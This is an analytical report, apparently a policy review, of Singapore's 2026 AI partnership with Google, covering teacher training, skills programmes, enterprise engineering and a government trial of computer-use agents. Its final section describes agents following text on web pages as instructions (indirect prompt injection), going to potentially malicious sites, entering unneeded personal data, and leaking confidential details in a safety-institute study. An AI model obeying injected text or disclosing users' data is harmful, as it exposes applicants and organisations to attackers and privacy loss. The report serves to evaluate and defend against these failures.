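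Education Minister Desmond Lee told new teachers that the roadmap should help them decide "when, how and whether" to use AI (*Speech by Minister for Education Mr Desmond Lee at the Teachers' Investiture*, 2026). A teacher who completes the training and then leaves AI out of a lesson may therefore be doing what the ministry wants, and a high rate of Gemini use would not show that the training had worked.

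### Time saved

MDDI and Google said in May that the tools give teachers more time for teaching and mentoring. The best local data come from the OECD's international survey of teachers. About 3,500 teachers and their principals in Singapore answered it between April and August 2024, according to Stomp's *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer*. They came from all 145 secondary schools and ten private schools.

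Teachers in Singapore were already heavy users of AI. The Financial Express' *Singapore teachers among most active users of AI in education* reports that 75% used it to teach or to support pupils' learning, compared with an average of 36% across the survey. About 82% agreed that it helped them design or improve lessons. But according to figures in Stomp's *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers*, their working week had become slightly longer since 2018.

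| Hours per week | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 46 | 47.3 |
| Preparing lessons | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Marking | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Administration | About 4 | About 4 |

Teachers spent longer than before preparing lessons, the task for which most of them credit AI. They may have used AI to prepare better lessons, and their hours might have risen further without it, so the increase does not prove that AI wastes time. The fall in marking time is equally hard to interpret, because schools have also dropped their mid-year examinations in recent years, leaving less to mark. The survey also took place before Google launched Gemini in Classroom.

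A randomised trial in England gives a clearer estimate of the time teachers can save. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools, published the results in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024). The trial involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. One group received ChatGPT and a guide to planning lessons with it, and the other planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent about 56 minutes a week planning lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, 31% less than the other group's average of about 81 minutes. Independent assessors found no noticeable difference in the quality of the lesson materials.

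If teachers in Singapore saved the same share of their 8.2 weekly hours of preparation as teachers in the England trial, they would each gain about two and a half hours a week. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the trial covered only one subject and many of Singapore's teachers already used AI. The teachers in England also had a guide written for the task, so the result reflects the combined effect of access to AI and training.

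Since September 2026, Chinese Language teachers in secondary schools have been able to use AI to mark essays. *Chinese Language teachers in secondary schools to use AI for marking essays* (Yap, 2026) reports that the ministry expects this to free time for work that needs human judgement. Teachers still have to review all the AI's comments, and frequent corrections could take up most of the time saved. The ministry could measure this by timing teachers with and without the tool, but it does not appear to have published any such results.

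### Effects on learning

There is even less local evidence about pupils. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether pupils' use of AI was linked to a decline in their thinking skills. The Ministry of Education replied in *Correlation between Students' Use of AI and Cognitive Skills Decline* (2026) that it had no Singapore data on this and was studying how AI affects learning. It added that, according to international research, badly structured use can weaken pupils' recall and grasp of simple concepts.

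Two experiments abroad suggest that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on the tool's design. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI, and students whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers solved 127% more. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same as those who had practised without it.

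*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from a lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor as from another lesson in class. However, Harvard undergraduates are unusually able and motivated, and the study tested them straight after each lesson, so it did not show how much they would remember a term later.

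These results support the ministry's decision to give younger pupils an assistant that does not give them answers, but they do not show that this assistant works. In the Turkish study, the hints prevented the harm but did not raise exam scores, so the ministry would still need to test its own tool by having pupils who use it sit an exam without AI.

In 2027, A*STAR will begin collecting data for a longer study of how children in Singapore use AI and how this affects their learning and well-being. Separating cause from effect will be difficult, since pupils who are already behind may turn to AI more often. The ministry is also running shorter projects with schools because AI may change too quickly for the long study to guide lessons.

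### Skills Ignition SG

Skills Ignition SG is the best known of Google's Majulah AI training programmes. Google and three government agencies started it in 2020 with a goal of training 3,000 people, and by May 2026 it had trained 28,000.

Google's *Expanding our AI investments in Singapore* shows that the 28,000 figure combines on-the-job traineeships with online courses. The traineeship takes 12 months full-time, which Google describes as three months of outside training followed by nine months of work at its Singapore office, in fields such as digital marketing and cloud computing. A trainee gets far more preparation than someone who takes an online course, but each counts as one person in the total. Google has not published how many of the 28,000 did the traineeship.

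The clearest evidence on jobs dates from when the programme had trained about 5,500 people. The Edge Singapore reported that three in four members of the previous cohort found jobs within six months of graduating. By then, 37 companies had joined a group of employers interested in hiring graduates. This is encouraging, but The Edge's report doesn't give the size of the cohort or the share of trainees who dropped out. There was also no comparison group, and people who commit to a year of full-time training might have found work anyway.

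Later claims are vaguer. Public First, the consultancy behind the S$3.3 billion research estimate, wrote that more than 20,000 people had "unlocked new career opportunities" through the programme, which could mean anything from a new job to a finished online course. Google also publishes stories of successful trainees, including a man with a diploma in aviation who became a generative AI engineer at the software company SAP. Such stories show that the traineeship can lead to a career in technology, but not how often it does.

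No completion rate, job-placement rate or wage result for the 28,000 appears to be public. The "8%+" salary figure on the Majulah AI website is a projection, which Google labels as a potential increase from AI-driven productivity. It was not measured among the programme's graduates.

### The AI Challenge and other courses

The Skills Ignition SG AI Challenge is for people in non-technical jobs. By May 2026, Google and IMDA had enrolled 600 trainees and 27 organisations. The programme's website, Google's *Skills Ignition AI Challenge 2026*, had advertised a limit of 500 participants, and the partners have not explained the difference.

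The challenge was open to final-year students, jobseekers and mid-career staff in accountancy, human resources, law, and sales and marketing. Google asked them to set aside ten hours a week. In May they took online classes and proposed an AI solution to a real business problem. The 50 best were then due to have three mentoring sessions with business leaders in June and compete in a final in July for a top prize of S$5,000.

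This format produces better evidence of skill than a certificate of attendance, because each participant must submit a piece of work. But only about one in twelve of the 600 could receive mentoring. Google and IMDA have not reported how many trainees finished, how many found jobs, or how many of the 27 organisations still use what the trainees designed.

Some course descriptions are also exaggerated. Google tells human resources staff that they can use NotebookLM, its tool for answering questions about a user's own documents, to write a "100% compliant" staff handbook. No AI tool can guarantee compliance, and the handbook could be wrong if one of the documents is out of date. A good course would teach participants to look for such errors.

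Majulah AI also includes programmes for start-ups and several for students. At the AI Living Labs, which the Ministry of Education supports, students at ITE College East, a vocational college, and Nanyang Polytechnic work on problems from local companies. Google wants the labs to teach AI skills to 50,000 students and educators by 2027. The broadest programme is Gemini Academy, which the May announcement offers to "every Singaporean, including our seniors". The announcement doesn't describe the lessons or give a target for the number of learners.

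### Nanyang Technological University

On 30 October 2026, Google signed a memorandum with Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The partners will explore work in four areas: AI across the campus, models for regional languages, scientific research and AI safety. Xinhua's *NTU Singapore, Google deepen AI collaboration* (2026) reports that Google's training and tools are meant to support the university's target of including AI in 40% of undergraduate courses by 2030.

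The target predates both the memorandum and the national partnership. NTU Singapore announced it on 6 April in *Empowering students to thrive in the age of AI* (2026), when only 5% of courses outside computing and AI degrees included AI. A typical degree has about 40 courses, so the number that include AI would rise from about two to 16. AI tutors will help students with the material in half of these 16, and students will build and manage AI agents in the other half. An engineering student might, for instance, use agents to generate car designs and simulate how much energy each would use.

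NTU also said in April that all undergraduates would get Google's premium AI tools from August 2026, along with computing credits to run their agents. The courses will take longer, until 2030, and the university has not said how much AI a course must contain to count towards the target. A compulsory course will teach students to judge whether an agent's output is accurate and ethical, a skill that will probably stay useful for longer than any particular tool.

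NTU expects its graduates to take their agents with them and to have an advantage in the job market. This may be optimistic, because employers might not let new graduates connect personal agents to company data, and the university has not explained who will pay for the computing after graduation or whether the agents will work on another company's platform. NTU could test its claim by comparing the jobs and salaries of graduates from before and after the change.

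### Training on one company's products

Google's programmes teach Google's products. The AI Challenge uses Gemini and NotebookLM, and NTU's students will build agents with Google's software. People who learn these tools may go on to work for employers that use Microsoft's or OpenAI's instead. The training can also serve as marketing. Each participant in the challenge gets a free three-month trial of a paid Google plan, but has to enter payment details and will start to pay unless they cancel.

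Although the training uses Google's tools, much of what people learn should carry over to other products. An accountant who can break an audit into steps, give clear instructions and check the results against the original records can do so with any good chatbot. Learners also need a tool to practise on, and Google can teach its own at little or no cost to them.

AI education in Singapore also involves more than one company. The National University of Singapore gave all its students and staff access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu from 31 August, according to CNA's *NUS students to get ChatGPT access; AI module compulsory for incoming freshmen* (2026). The Online Citizen's *Singapore to embed baseline AI skills across all higher education courses* (2026) describes a national requirement for all higher education students to learn baseline AI skills from 2027. Graduates as a group will therefore know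 several companies' products.

That does not help a jobseeker whose only training is a Google course. IMDA, as Google's partner in the AI Challenge, could ask for one exercise in which participants do the same task with two companies' tools and compare the mistakes. Participants would learn which of their skills transfer, and employers would have less reason to worry about which product a participant trained on.

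## Enterprise innovation: Google's engineers and Singapore's companies

The partnership's third aim is to help companies innovate. For this, Google offers programmes for start-ups and engineers who build AI systems inside a customer's business. It has opened an engineering centre in Singapore and hired quickly for it, but does not appear to have published measured results from its engineers' work with companies there. The engineers seem best suited to large companies, while most companies that have not yet adopted AI are small.

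### What a forward deployed engineer does

Google's forward deployed engineers spend weeks with a client and build a system from start to finish, according to *Google ramps up hiring for its Singapore engineering centre* (Cheong, 2026). They combine this with the work of a consultant, who studies a company and recommends what to do but often leaves someone else to build the system. A company that buys ordinary business software, by contrast, gets a finished product and has to fit its work around it.

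Lee (2026), in *The hottest new AI job*, and a job advert from Google (2026) give a fairly clear picture of the work:

1. The engineer takes a crash course in the client's business, technology and compliance rules.
2. In "discovery sessions" with managers, the engineer looks for a problem that AI could solve.
3. The engineer builds the software with the client's own engineers, who know the data and the older systems it has to work with.
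4. The client puts the system into daily use, and the engineer helps sceptical staff get used to it.

A project takes six weeks to six months. Yap Wei Yih, who does this job for Google in Singapore, has worked on guardrails for a bank's AI customer service agents. Guardrails limit what an AI system may say or do. They might stop a bank's agent from promising a loan or revealing another customer's balance.

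A supplier's engineer, unlike an independent consultant, is there to build on the supplier's technology. Google's engineer has little reason to recommend a competitor's model or a better spreadsheet, even if it would solve the problem. The same is true of the engineering team that OpenAI plans for Singapore.

### Grab and Nanyang Inc

The best-known local customer is Grab, the ride-hailing and delivery company. People make more than 10 million voice calls a month through its app, and drivers and passengers in Southeast Asia often have no common language. Google's engineers worked with Grab on a translation system that accounts for dialect, accent and tone. The system also has to respond quickly enough for a natural conversation, even though it can translate a sentence better if it waits for the end.

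In a second project, Google DeepMind's researchers helped adapt a weather model for Grab's food deliveries. The adapted model predicts rain, humidity and wind for smaller areas and shorter periods, so Grab can tell riders when to set off and when to take a break.

Neither company appears to have published the translation system's error rate or the weather model's effect on late orders. Grab could measure both fairly easily. For instance, it could offer translation on a random half of eligible calls and compare ride cancellation rates.

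Results are available for a much smaller company, Nanyang Inc, which supplies tents and logistics for events. Liu (2026) reports in *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and its Effects on Firm Performance* that its staff worked with several unconnected systems, took a long time to prepare complicated quotes and made mistakes tracking stock. The company first tried a chatbot for web enquiries, which cut the time staff spent answering them by 82%.

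An outside technology vendor then built a single platform for Nanyang Inc on Vertex AI and BigQuery, Google's cloud services for AI and for data. If a customer writes to ask for tents and chairs for a wedding, AI agents work out which items are needed, check the stock and produce a quotation and an invoice. Nanyang Inc reported these results:

- Orders took 67% less time to process.
- Staff saved 850 hours a month, roughly the working time of five full-time employees.
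- Customer retention was 65% higher.
- The return on investment was 257% within the first year. By the usual definition, S$100,000 of spending would have earned back the S$100,000 and S$257,000 more.

The numbers are impressive, but they come from a company the government chose as a success story, and there is no similar company to compare it with. Some of the gain probably came from replacing several systems with one, which would have helped even without AI. The project also shows that a company can build on Google's technology without Google's engineers.

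### The engineering centre

Google announced its Google Cloud Singapore Engineering Center in February 2026 and officially opened it on 15 September. It is the company's first engineering centre in Southeast Asia, according to Xinhua's *Google Cloud opens first Southeast Asia engineering center in Singapore* (2026), and has specialists in AI, data, networking and storage as well as frontline support staff. It shares a site with Google DeepMind's laboratory, so engineers can take customers' hard problems to researchers nearby.

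Google hired more than 85 specialists for the centre's first phase in under six months. They make up less than 3% of its Singapore workforce of more than 3,000. Google has not said how many of them are forward deployed engineers. CNA's *AI talent in Singapore* (2026) describes their task as turning research into products for Google's customers worldwide, so not all of them work only for local companies.

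CNA reports that MDDI expects the centre to help build capabilities. Pee Beng Kong of the Economic Development Board, which supported the centre's expansion, said the new jobs would let Singaporeans gain expertise in frontier technologies. Neither agency appears to have set a target. They could count how many of the engineers are Singaporean and how many later take their skills to local companies.

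Lee reports that the recruitment agency Randstad counted more than 400 adverts for forward deployed engineers in Singapore in 2025, up from 80 a year earlier. Moe Abdula, a Google Cloud vice-president, took the speed of Google's hiring as proof that "talent is abundant". Other employers might disagree, and some of Google's recruits may have left local companies that also needed them.

### Programmes for start-ups

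The May agreement names two programmes for start-ups, entrepreneurs and developers, "Google for Startups Accelerator: AI First" and "AI Cloud Takeoff". An accelerator is a short programme that gives young companies mentoring and technical help. Google already ran both under its Majulah AI initiative. Google's joint release with MDDI does not describe what participants receive or how earlier participants have done.

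Five days later, Google Cloud (2026) announced Google for Startups Accelerator: Southeast Asia, a programme with Enterprise Singapore, the government agency that helps local companies grow. Start-ups will get technical residencies in Silicon Valley and Singapore and help with AI engineering, and will partner with Google Cloud to reach customers.

Google Cloud also reported that its earlier initiatives had helped more than 200 start-ups in the region raise US$6.6 billion since 2018. This averages about US$33 million each, though a few very large investments could account for most of the total. Accelerators choose promising companies, which investors might have funded anyway. Comparing the participants with start-ups that narrowly missed a place would better show how much the programmes helped.

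### How many companies use AI

The best recent figures come from a Ministry of Manpower survey of 2,560 private establishments, conducted between January and March 2026. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports that 28.5% had adopted AI, but that total includes 7.4% that were only planning to use it. The share that had begun to use or test AI was therefore about 21%, made up of 6% that were testing it, 11.3% whose employees actively used it, and 3.8% that had built it into their business processes.

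AI adoption was 74.1% in information and communications and 56.4% in finance and insurance, but only 23.4% in retail and 21.9% in food and beverage services. It also rose with firm size, from 23.9% of firms with fewer than 25 employees to 76.4% of those with more than 500. The survey left out firms with fewer than ten employees, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Inaugural Release of Report on Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms*. Adoption across all companies is therefore probably lower.

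The survey also asked what made adoption difficult. The table shows the share of firms that named each problem.

| Problem | Fewer than 200 employees | More than 500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | 44.7% | 45.9% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 42.1% | 53.5% |
| Fitting AI into existing systems | 37.2% | 56.1% |
| Lack of a clear strategy | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| Staff resistance or low trust in AI | 30.8% | 28.7% |
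| Data privacy or security | 28.3% | 55.4% |

Google's engineers can help most with existing systems and data security, two problems that large firms name far more often than small firms do. Small firms may run into the same problems later, once they try to do more than give employees a chatbot. For now, they mention cost most often, and an expert who stays for months does little to reduce it.

About 71% of firms that were using or testing AI named higher productivity as its main effect, though this is the firms' opinion and not a measurement of output. A minister later told parliament that "around three in ten firms" had adopted AI and that about seven in ten of these reported better productivity, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure* (2026). About 15% of all firms reported this benefit, not the 20% that the minister's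 figures suggest, because the "three in ten" included firms that were only planning to use AI, and the productivity result did not.

### The programme for 10,000 enterprises

The government's main response to low adoption is the National AI Impact Programme, which MDDI launched on 2 March 2026 to reach a target of 10,000 enterprises over three years. That is about one in 30 of Singapore's roughly 300,000 enterprises. According to EDB, Teo promised to help them "use AI meaningfully". MDDI does not appear to have defined that phrase, so it is unclear whether a company that only attends a course would count.

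The programme includes a bootcamp for business leaders. Fintech News Singapore reports that participants build small AI projects they can put into use in under three months, and draw up a plan with milestones and performance indicators. IMDA wants to help 2,000 leaders this way over three years. The consultancy EY-Parthenon ran the first course, and Boston Consulting Group was due to follow.

Small companies can also get advice, training and free workshops through a separate scheme that IMDA runs with the bank DBS. In a DBS survey, 39% of small and medium-sized companies wanted expert advice on AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *DBS, Singapore Agencies Expand GenAI Programme to Support SME Digital Transformation* (2026). Small companies that choose an AI product from IMDA's approved list may get a grant for up to half the cost. The grant addresses cost more directly than anything in Google's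 agreement.

### Does AI make companies grow?

On 11 August 2026, the Ministry of Trade and Industry published Liu's study of AI and company performance, the source of the Nanyang Inc case. Liu counted a company as an AI user if it had posted at least one AI-related job on the government's MyCareersFuture website between 2018 and 2024. This gave her 1,555 companies, about 8% of those in her data.

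She matched them with similar companies that had posted no such job and compared how each group changed after the first advert. If an AI user's revenue grew by 20% and its match's by 4%, she would attribute the 16-percentage-point gap to AI. This method is known as difference-in-differences.

| Time since the first AI-related advert | Employment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | +4%* | +8%* |
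| One year | +7%* | +16%* |
| Two years | +3% | +13% |
| Three years | −1% | +9% |
| Four years | −14% | +17% |

An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The study's main text and news reports based on it give the employment gain after one year as 8%, but the detailed results in the annex show 7%. From the second year, the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gains last. Liu found no significant increase in profit or productivity in any year. She suggests that companies may first have to pay for training, data systems and new ways of working.

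The study is better evidence than a simple comparison between companies with and without AI. The matched groups had followed similar paths for up to three years before the first advert, so the AI users were not already pulling ahead. Liu also accounted for government grants and earlier use of digital technology.

Even so, the study does not prove that AI caused the growth. A company that wins a large contract may hire many people at once, including an AI specialist, and its revenue would rise whether or not the specialist achieved anything. Similar growth in earlier years does not rule this out. Some of the rise in employment may be the AI hires themselves, since one new employee adds 10% to a staff of ten. Liu acknowledges that her methods reduce but cannot eliminate such selection bias.

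The study offers even less evidence about Google's engineers. Liu's measure probably misses companies that rely on outside vendors or ready-made tools, which are the companies Google and the government want to help. The data also end in 2024, before most companies had tried AI agents. Will Cong, a professor at Nanyang Technological University, warned that if newer AI only does workers' existing work more cheaply, it could displace them even as revenue rises (NTU's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026)).

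MDDI could get stronger evidence from its own programme by choosing the first group of companies by lottery if more apply than it can help at once. It could then compare their revenue and productivity with those of the companies still waiting.

### Can Google's engineers reach small companies?

Google's engineers are unlikely to reach many companies because there are so few of them. Even if all 85 specialists were forward deployed engineers and each handled a project alone, they could complete only about 500 to 2,200 projects in three years. The true capacity is lower because some of the specialists have other jobs and large projects need teams.

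Cost is another obstacle. A mid-career engineer of this kind earns at least S$120,000 a year, so six months of one engineer's work costs at least S$60,000 in pay alone. Google does not appear to have published what it charges, and it may absorb some of the cost to win a cloud customer. But it has much more reason to do so for a bank that will spend millions on cloud services than for a restaurant.

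Small companies are more likely to get Google's technology through vendors, as Nanyang Inc did. In April Google Cloud (2026) announced a US$750 million fund for consultancies, software companies and other partners around the world. It pays for training, prototypes and teams of Google's engineers to work with the partners. The fund could spread expertise much further than the Singapore centre can, although Google has not said how much of the money will go to Singapore or to projects for small companies.

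### Ties to one cloud

Companies that accept Google's help will usually find it harder to leave Google's cloud. If Nanyang Inc wanted to move, it could copy its customer and stock records fairly easily. But it would also have to reconnect its AI agents to those records, adapt their instructions to another platform and retest whether they quote the right prices. A company without its own engineers would have to pay a vendor to do all of this.

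Google's incentives to partners add to the problem. Samrah Khan, a Google director, said some of the fund's incentives would go to partners that "have made a bet on Google's AI platform" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud's $750M Partner Bet*). A small company may think it is getting neutral advice from such a partner. BCG, one of the consultancies in the government's bootcamp programme, also has a partnership with Google Cloud. This does not mean its advice is biased, but IMDA could require the consultancies to disclose such ties to participants.

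Start-ups face a similar choice. Google offers those with early funding up to US$350,000 in cloud credits, according to Google Cloud's *AI and Cloud Computing Services*. The credits let a start-up test an idea before it has customers. Once they run out, it has to either pay for Google's cloud or use scarce engineering time to move its product elsewhere.

Dependence on a supplier can still be worthwhile. If Nanyang Inc's figures are right, it recovered its investment several times over in the first year, a return it would have missed if it had refused Google's technology for fear of lock-in. Google's cloud also offers more than 200 AI models, so a customer can change models without changing clouds.

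Some of Google's tools do not create this dependence. The logistics company iHub Solutions, another of Liu's examples, uses Google's OR-Tools in a system that cut the time to plan delivery routes from 15 minutes to three. OR-Tools is open source and can run on any company's cloud. A company working with Google's engineers could ask them to use such tools where possible, and insist on owning the code and tests they write.

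## A secure ecosystem: the trial of computer-use agents and the work on safety tests

The partnership's fourth aim is to create a secure ecosystem for AI. Google and three government agencies have finished a trial of computer-use agents, and Google DeepMind is researching safety benchmarks with IMDA and the MLCommons consortium. In the trial, agents checked websites, tested chatbots and helped fill in applications for social assistance. They also mistook text on web pages for instructions and entered personal information that the forms did not need.

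### How a computer-use agent works

Most programs exchange information through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program can send to another. A computer-use agent can do without one because it works with the same screens as a person. It repeats five steps until it finishes the task or reaches a limit:

1. **Capture:** software takes a screenshot and sends it to an AI model, with the goal and a record of earlier steps.
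2. **Interpret:** the model works out what is on the screen, such as a search box or an error message.
3. **Choose:** the model picks one action, such as clicking a button or typing a word.
4. **Act:** the software carries out the action in the browser.
5. **Look again:** the software takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to check whether the action worked.

Suppose an agent has to test the search function on a ministry's website. It finds the search box, types "childcare subsidy" and clicks the button. The next screenshot shows a page that is still loading, so the agent waits and looks again. When the results appear, it notes how long they took.

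The model can make mistakes at every step. It may misread small print, click the wrong button, or skip the last step and assume that the click worked. It also takes in everything on the screen, including text that a stranger put there. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a guide to software for isolating such agents, warns that an agent with unrestricted access could get into internal systems or send data out of them. Developers therefore usually give the agent a separate browser or desktop.

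### The AI Agents Sandbox

A sandbox is a controlled environment for trying out technology before wider use. Teo announced this one on 28 August 2025 in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* (2025). Google gave the agencies early access to its Project Mariner Computer Use API, a tool for building computer-use agents. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), the official summary of the results, confirms that the sandbox began in August 2025, not in 2023 as IT Brief Asia reports, and lasted about four months.

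Google and the agencies published their white paper on 20 May 2026, about five months after the trial ended. In June, Google added computer use to its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation* (Abdullahi, 2026). Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes below, but only new tests could show whether they do.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) cautions that results for computer use are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. An agency that uses the same model on different websites could therefore get quite different results.

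The partners chose three uses with different levels of risk. CSA's summary describes each outcome in words, without the number of attempts, an error rate or a comparison with human staff.

#### Checking government websites

In the first use, the agents looked for faults in government websites. They measured how quickly pages responded and whether searches returned results within a set time. The testers had also planted faults, including inactive pages, filler text and addresses from a staging site, a private copy on which developers try out changes. CSA reports that the agents identified these correctly.

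This is a good first task because the agent mostly reads public pages, and an engineer can check any fault it reports, losing a few minutes if it is a false alarm.

Ordinary scripts can already measure how long pages take to load and find dead links, probably more cheaply. The agent is more useful for faults that nobody has written a rule for, such as a page that loads normally but still contains a developer's note to a colleague. To decide whether the agent is worth paying for, GovTech would need to know how many real faults it finds that scripts miss, and how many false alarms it raises. Tests with planted faults can't measure the first number, because the testers chose the faults and knew where they were.

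#### Safety-testing chatbots

Before an agency launches a chatbot, it needs to know how the chatbot responds to abusive, misleading or dangerous requests. Testing this by hand means typing a long list of prompts into a chat window and recording the replies. In the second use, computer-use agents did this work on chatbots with different screen layouts.

Fintech News Singapore reported that the agents entered prompts with close to full accuracy, even in different languages and formats. CSA concluded that they could test chatbots reliably on a large scale and save much manual effort, though with some errors.

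In a safety test, judging the chatbot's reply is harder than typing in the prompt, and the accuracy result does not cover this judgment. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request in its first sentence and then answer it in the third. If the agent marks this reply as a refusal, the agency could launch an unsafe chatbot with a good test score.

Early in the trial, the model's default safety filters interrupted the tests by blocking some of the harmful-looking prompts, which the agent had to process before it could type them. The filters were working as Google designed them to, but safety testing requires sending messages that ordinary users should not send.

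CSA recommends systems that are safe by default but allow limited customisation. For example, an agency might get permission to relax certain filters for named testers in a closed environment. Often only the supplier can make such a change, so it helped to have Google in the trial.

#### Applying for social assistance

The third use carried the most risk. When Teo announced the sandbox, she said people seeking help can feel lost among the many organisations and programmes that offer it. She suggested that an AI assistant could help social workers explain administrative requirements, leaving them more time for work such as counselling.

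In the trial, an agent guided users through an application from start to finish. It asked them about missing or inconsistent information, such as incomplete financial details. CSA expects that such agents could reduce the need for helplines, in-person help and follow-up calls about incomplete forms.

Those savings are only a possibility so far. CSA's summary does not state whether real applicants took part, how many forms were correct or whether anyone finished sooner. It also has no results for the people who struggle most with forms, such as those who read little English, and an agent that works well for a confident user might help them much less.

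### Misleading text, screenshots and unnecessary data

The most prominent security problem was indirect prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads, such as the contents of a web page, for instructions from its user. This can happen because the AI model receives the user's request and the page's contents together.

The partners tested this risk in the website and social assistance uses, on pages where an attacker could plausibly hide instructions, such as pages with advertisements. In the social assistance trial, the agent occasionally misread text on the page as an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious websites. CSA warns that a deceived agent could run an attacker's program on the computer.

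"Occasionally" could mean one attempt in ten or one in a thousand. The difference matters for a service with many users, because an attacker can show the same text to every user's agent and needs only a few agents to follow it.

Google recommends a layered defence that combines fixed controls with the model's ability to recognise an attack. For the social assistance agent, a fixed control could be a list of permitted government websites. The browser would block all other sites, even if text on a page misled the agent into trying to open one. This would not stop an attack from within a permitted site, so the agent would still need other protection.

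The agent creates privacy risks even without an attacker. It needs screenshots to work, but they can capture bank details, identity numbers and anything else on the screen. Fintech News Singapore reports that it was technically difficult to determine what the agent needed to see. Software could cover an identity number before taking the screenshot, for example, but the agent might need that number to fill in the next field.

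The partners also tested data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than a task requires. They gave the agent information the application did not ask for and checked whether it left this out. In "a significant number of cases" the agent entered some of the extra information in the form, and it only occasionally asked a person first.

Someone who gives the agent a folder of documents may disclose far more than they meant to. But more personal data can also make the agent more accurate, because it provides context for confusing questions. The partners describe this as a trade-off between usefulness and privacy. In many cases, giving the agent only the documents listed in the form's instructions would help with both.

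### A worked example of oversight

Under a rule in CSA's summary, higher-risk actions may need a person's approval in advance. Lower-risk actions can go ahead and be open to review later, as long as somebody can reverse the outcome and the people affected can seek redress.

In an invented case, a delivery driver who has lost his job applies for financial help for himself and his two children. A social worker starts the agent and gives it the driver's payslips, a bank statement, his tenancy agreement and a hospital letter about his son. The table applies CSA's rule to each step. The classification is an illustration and does not come from the white paper.

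| Step | What could go wrong | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Find the scheme and open the form | The agent picks the wrong scheme | Review afterwards |
| Copy his name and address into a draft | A typing error | Review afterwards, before submission |
| Fill in last month's income, which is missing from the payslips | The agent guesses | Ask him first |
| Decide whether his brother, who stays some nights, is part of the household | A wrong answer changes what he can receive | Prior approval |
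| Follow a link to an outside website | The link leads to a malicious site | Block, or prior approval |
| Upload the bank statement or hospital letter | He discloses private information that the scheme does not need | Prior approval |
| Sign the declaration and submit | He makes a false statement or loses the benefit | Prior approval |
| Check the status of the application a week later | The agent misreads the status | Review afterwards |

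The same action can move from one category to another. A wrong address in a draft is harmless if the social worker corrects it before submission. But if the website sends each page to the agency as soon as the agent completes it, private information could reach the agency before anyone has checked it. The agency would then need to change the form or require approval for each page.

Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on the applicant's circumstances. If the agency rejects the driver because of a wrong income figure, he can appeal and may eventually get the money, but by then he may have missed a month's rent. This is a good reason to treat the income field as high-risk, even though the figure is easy to correct in a database.

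If the social worker has to confirm 60 fields one at a time, she will probably start clicking without reading. It would be better to let the agent complete the harmless fields and draw her attention to the few that affect eligibility or privacy.

An AI form-filling assistant for caseworkers in California has features that would help. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports that the tool marks each field the AI has filled in and explains where the information came from. The tool also scans the form at the start and lists what is missing, so the caseworker can ask the client for everything at once. Its developers hid most of the technical detail after staff said it distracted them from the client.

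An agent that logs in with the driver's own account may be able to do everything he can, including changing his bank details. CSA acknowledges that identity and permission systems designed for human users may have to change. Ideally, the driver could allow the agent to prepare one application and do nothing else.

The government is planning some limits based on the same idea for agents used by its own staff. Selected public officers are testing an agent platform called "AI assistant desk", according to Marketing-Interactive (2026). Its planned safeguards include restrictions on deleting files and on emailing people outside the government, two actions that can be difficult or impossible to undo.

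### Data leaks without an attacker

A separate study provides the numbers that CSA's summary lacks, though for different agents and mostly different tasks. In June 2026, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, which test AI systems for their governments, published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues. It tested whether agents would leak sensitive information during ordinary work, with nobody trying to trick them.

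The researchers wrote 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling a refund and booking a flight. In one, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes also mentioned that the agent's own company was considering suing the other company. A good agent would send the summary to everyone but the legal reminder only to colleagues.

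Each institute built its own testing system and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed AI models, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the results against yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on more than 95% of the criteria at both institutes.

The table combines the two institutes' results. It leaves out 17 runs that exceeded a length limit, and the safety column also leaves out runs in which the agent never reached a potentially unsafe step.

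| Model | Runs with every correctness criterion met | Runs with every safety criterion met | Runs with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B (closed) | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C (open-weight) | 52% | 45% | 22% |

Only about 27% of all runs were fully correct and fully safe, although the agents met between 74% and 100% of individual criteria, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The share of fully successful runs is lower because a run had to meet every criterion to count. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten about 35% of the time.

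Agents that completed a task correctly did not always do so safely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In the Singapore institute's tests, models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run, yet none of their runs was fully safe. A company that checked only whether customers got an answer would have missed these failures. Model B made no safety error on this task.

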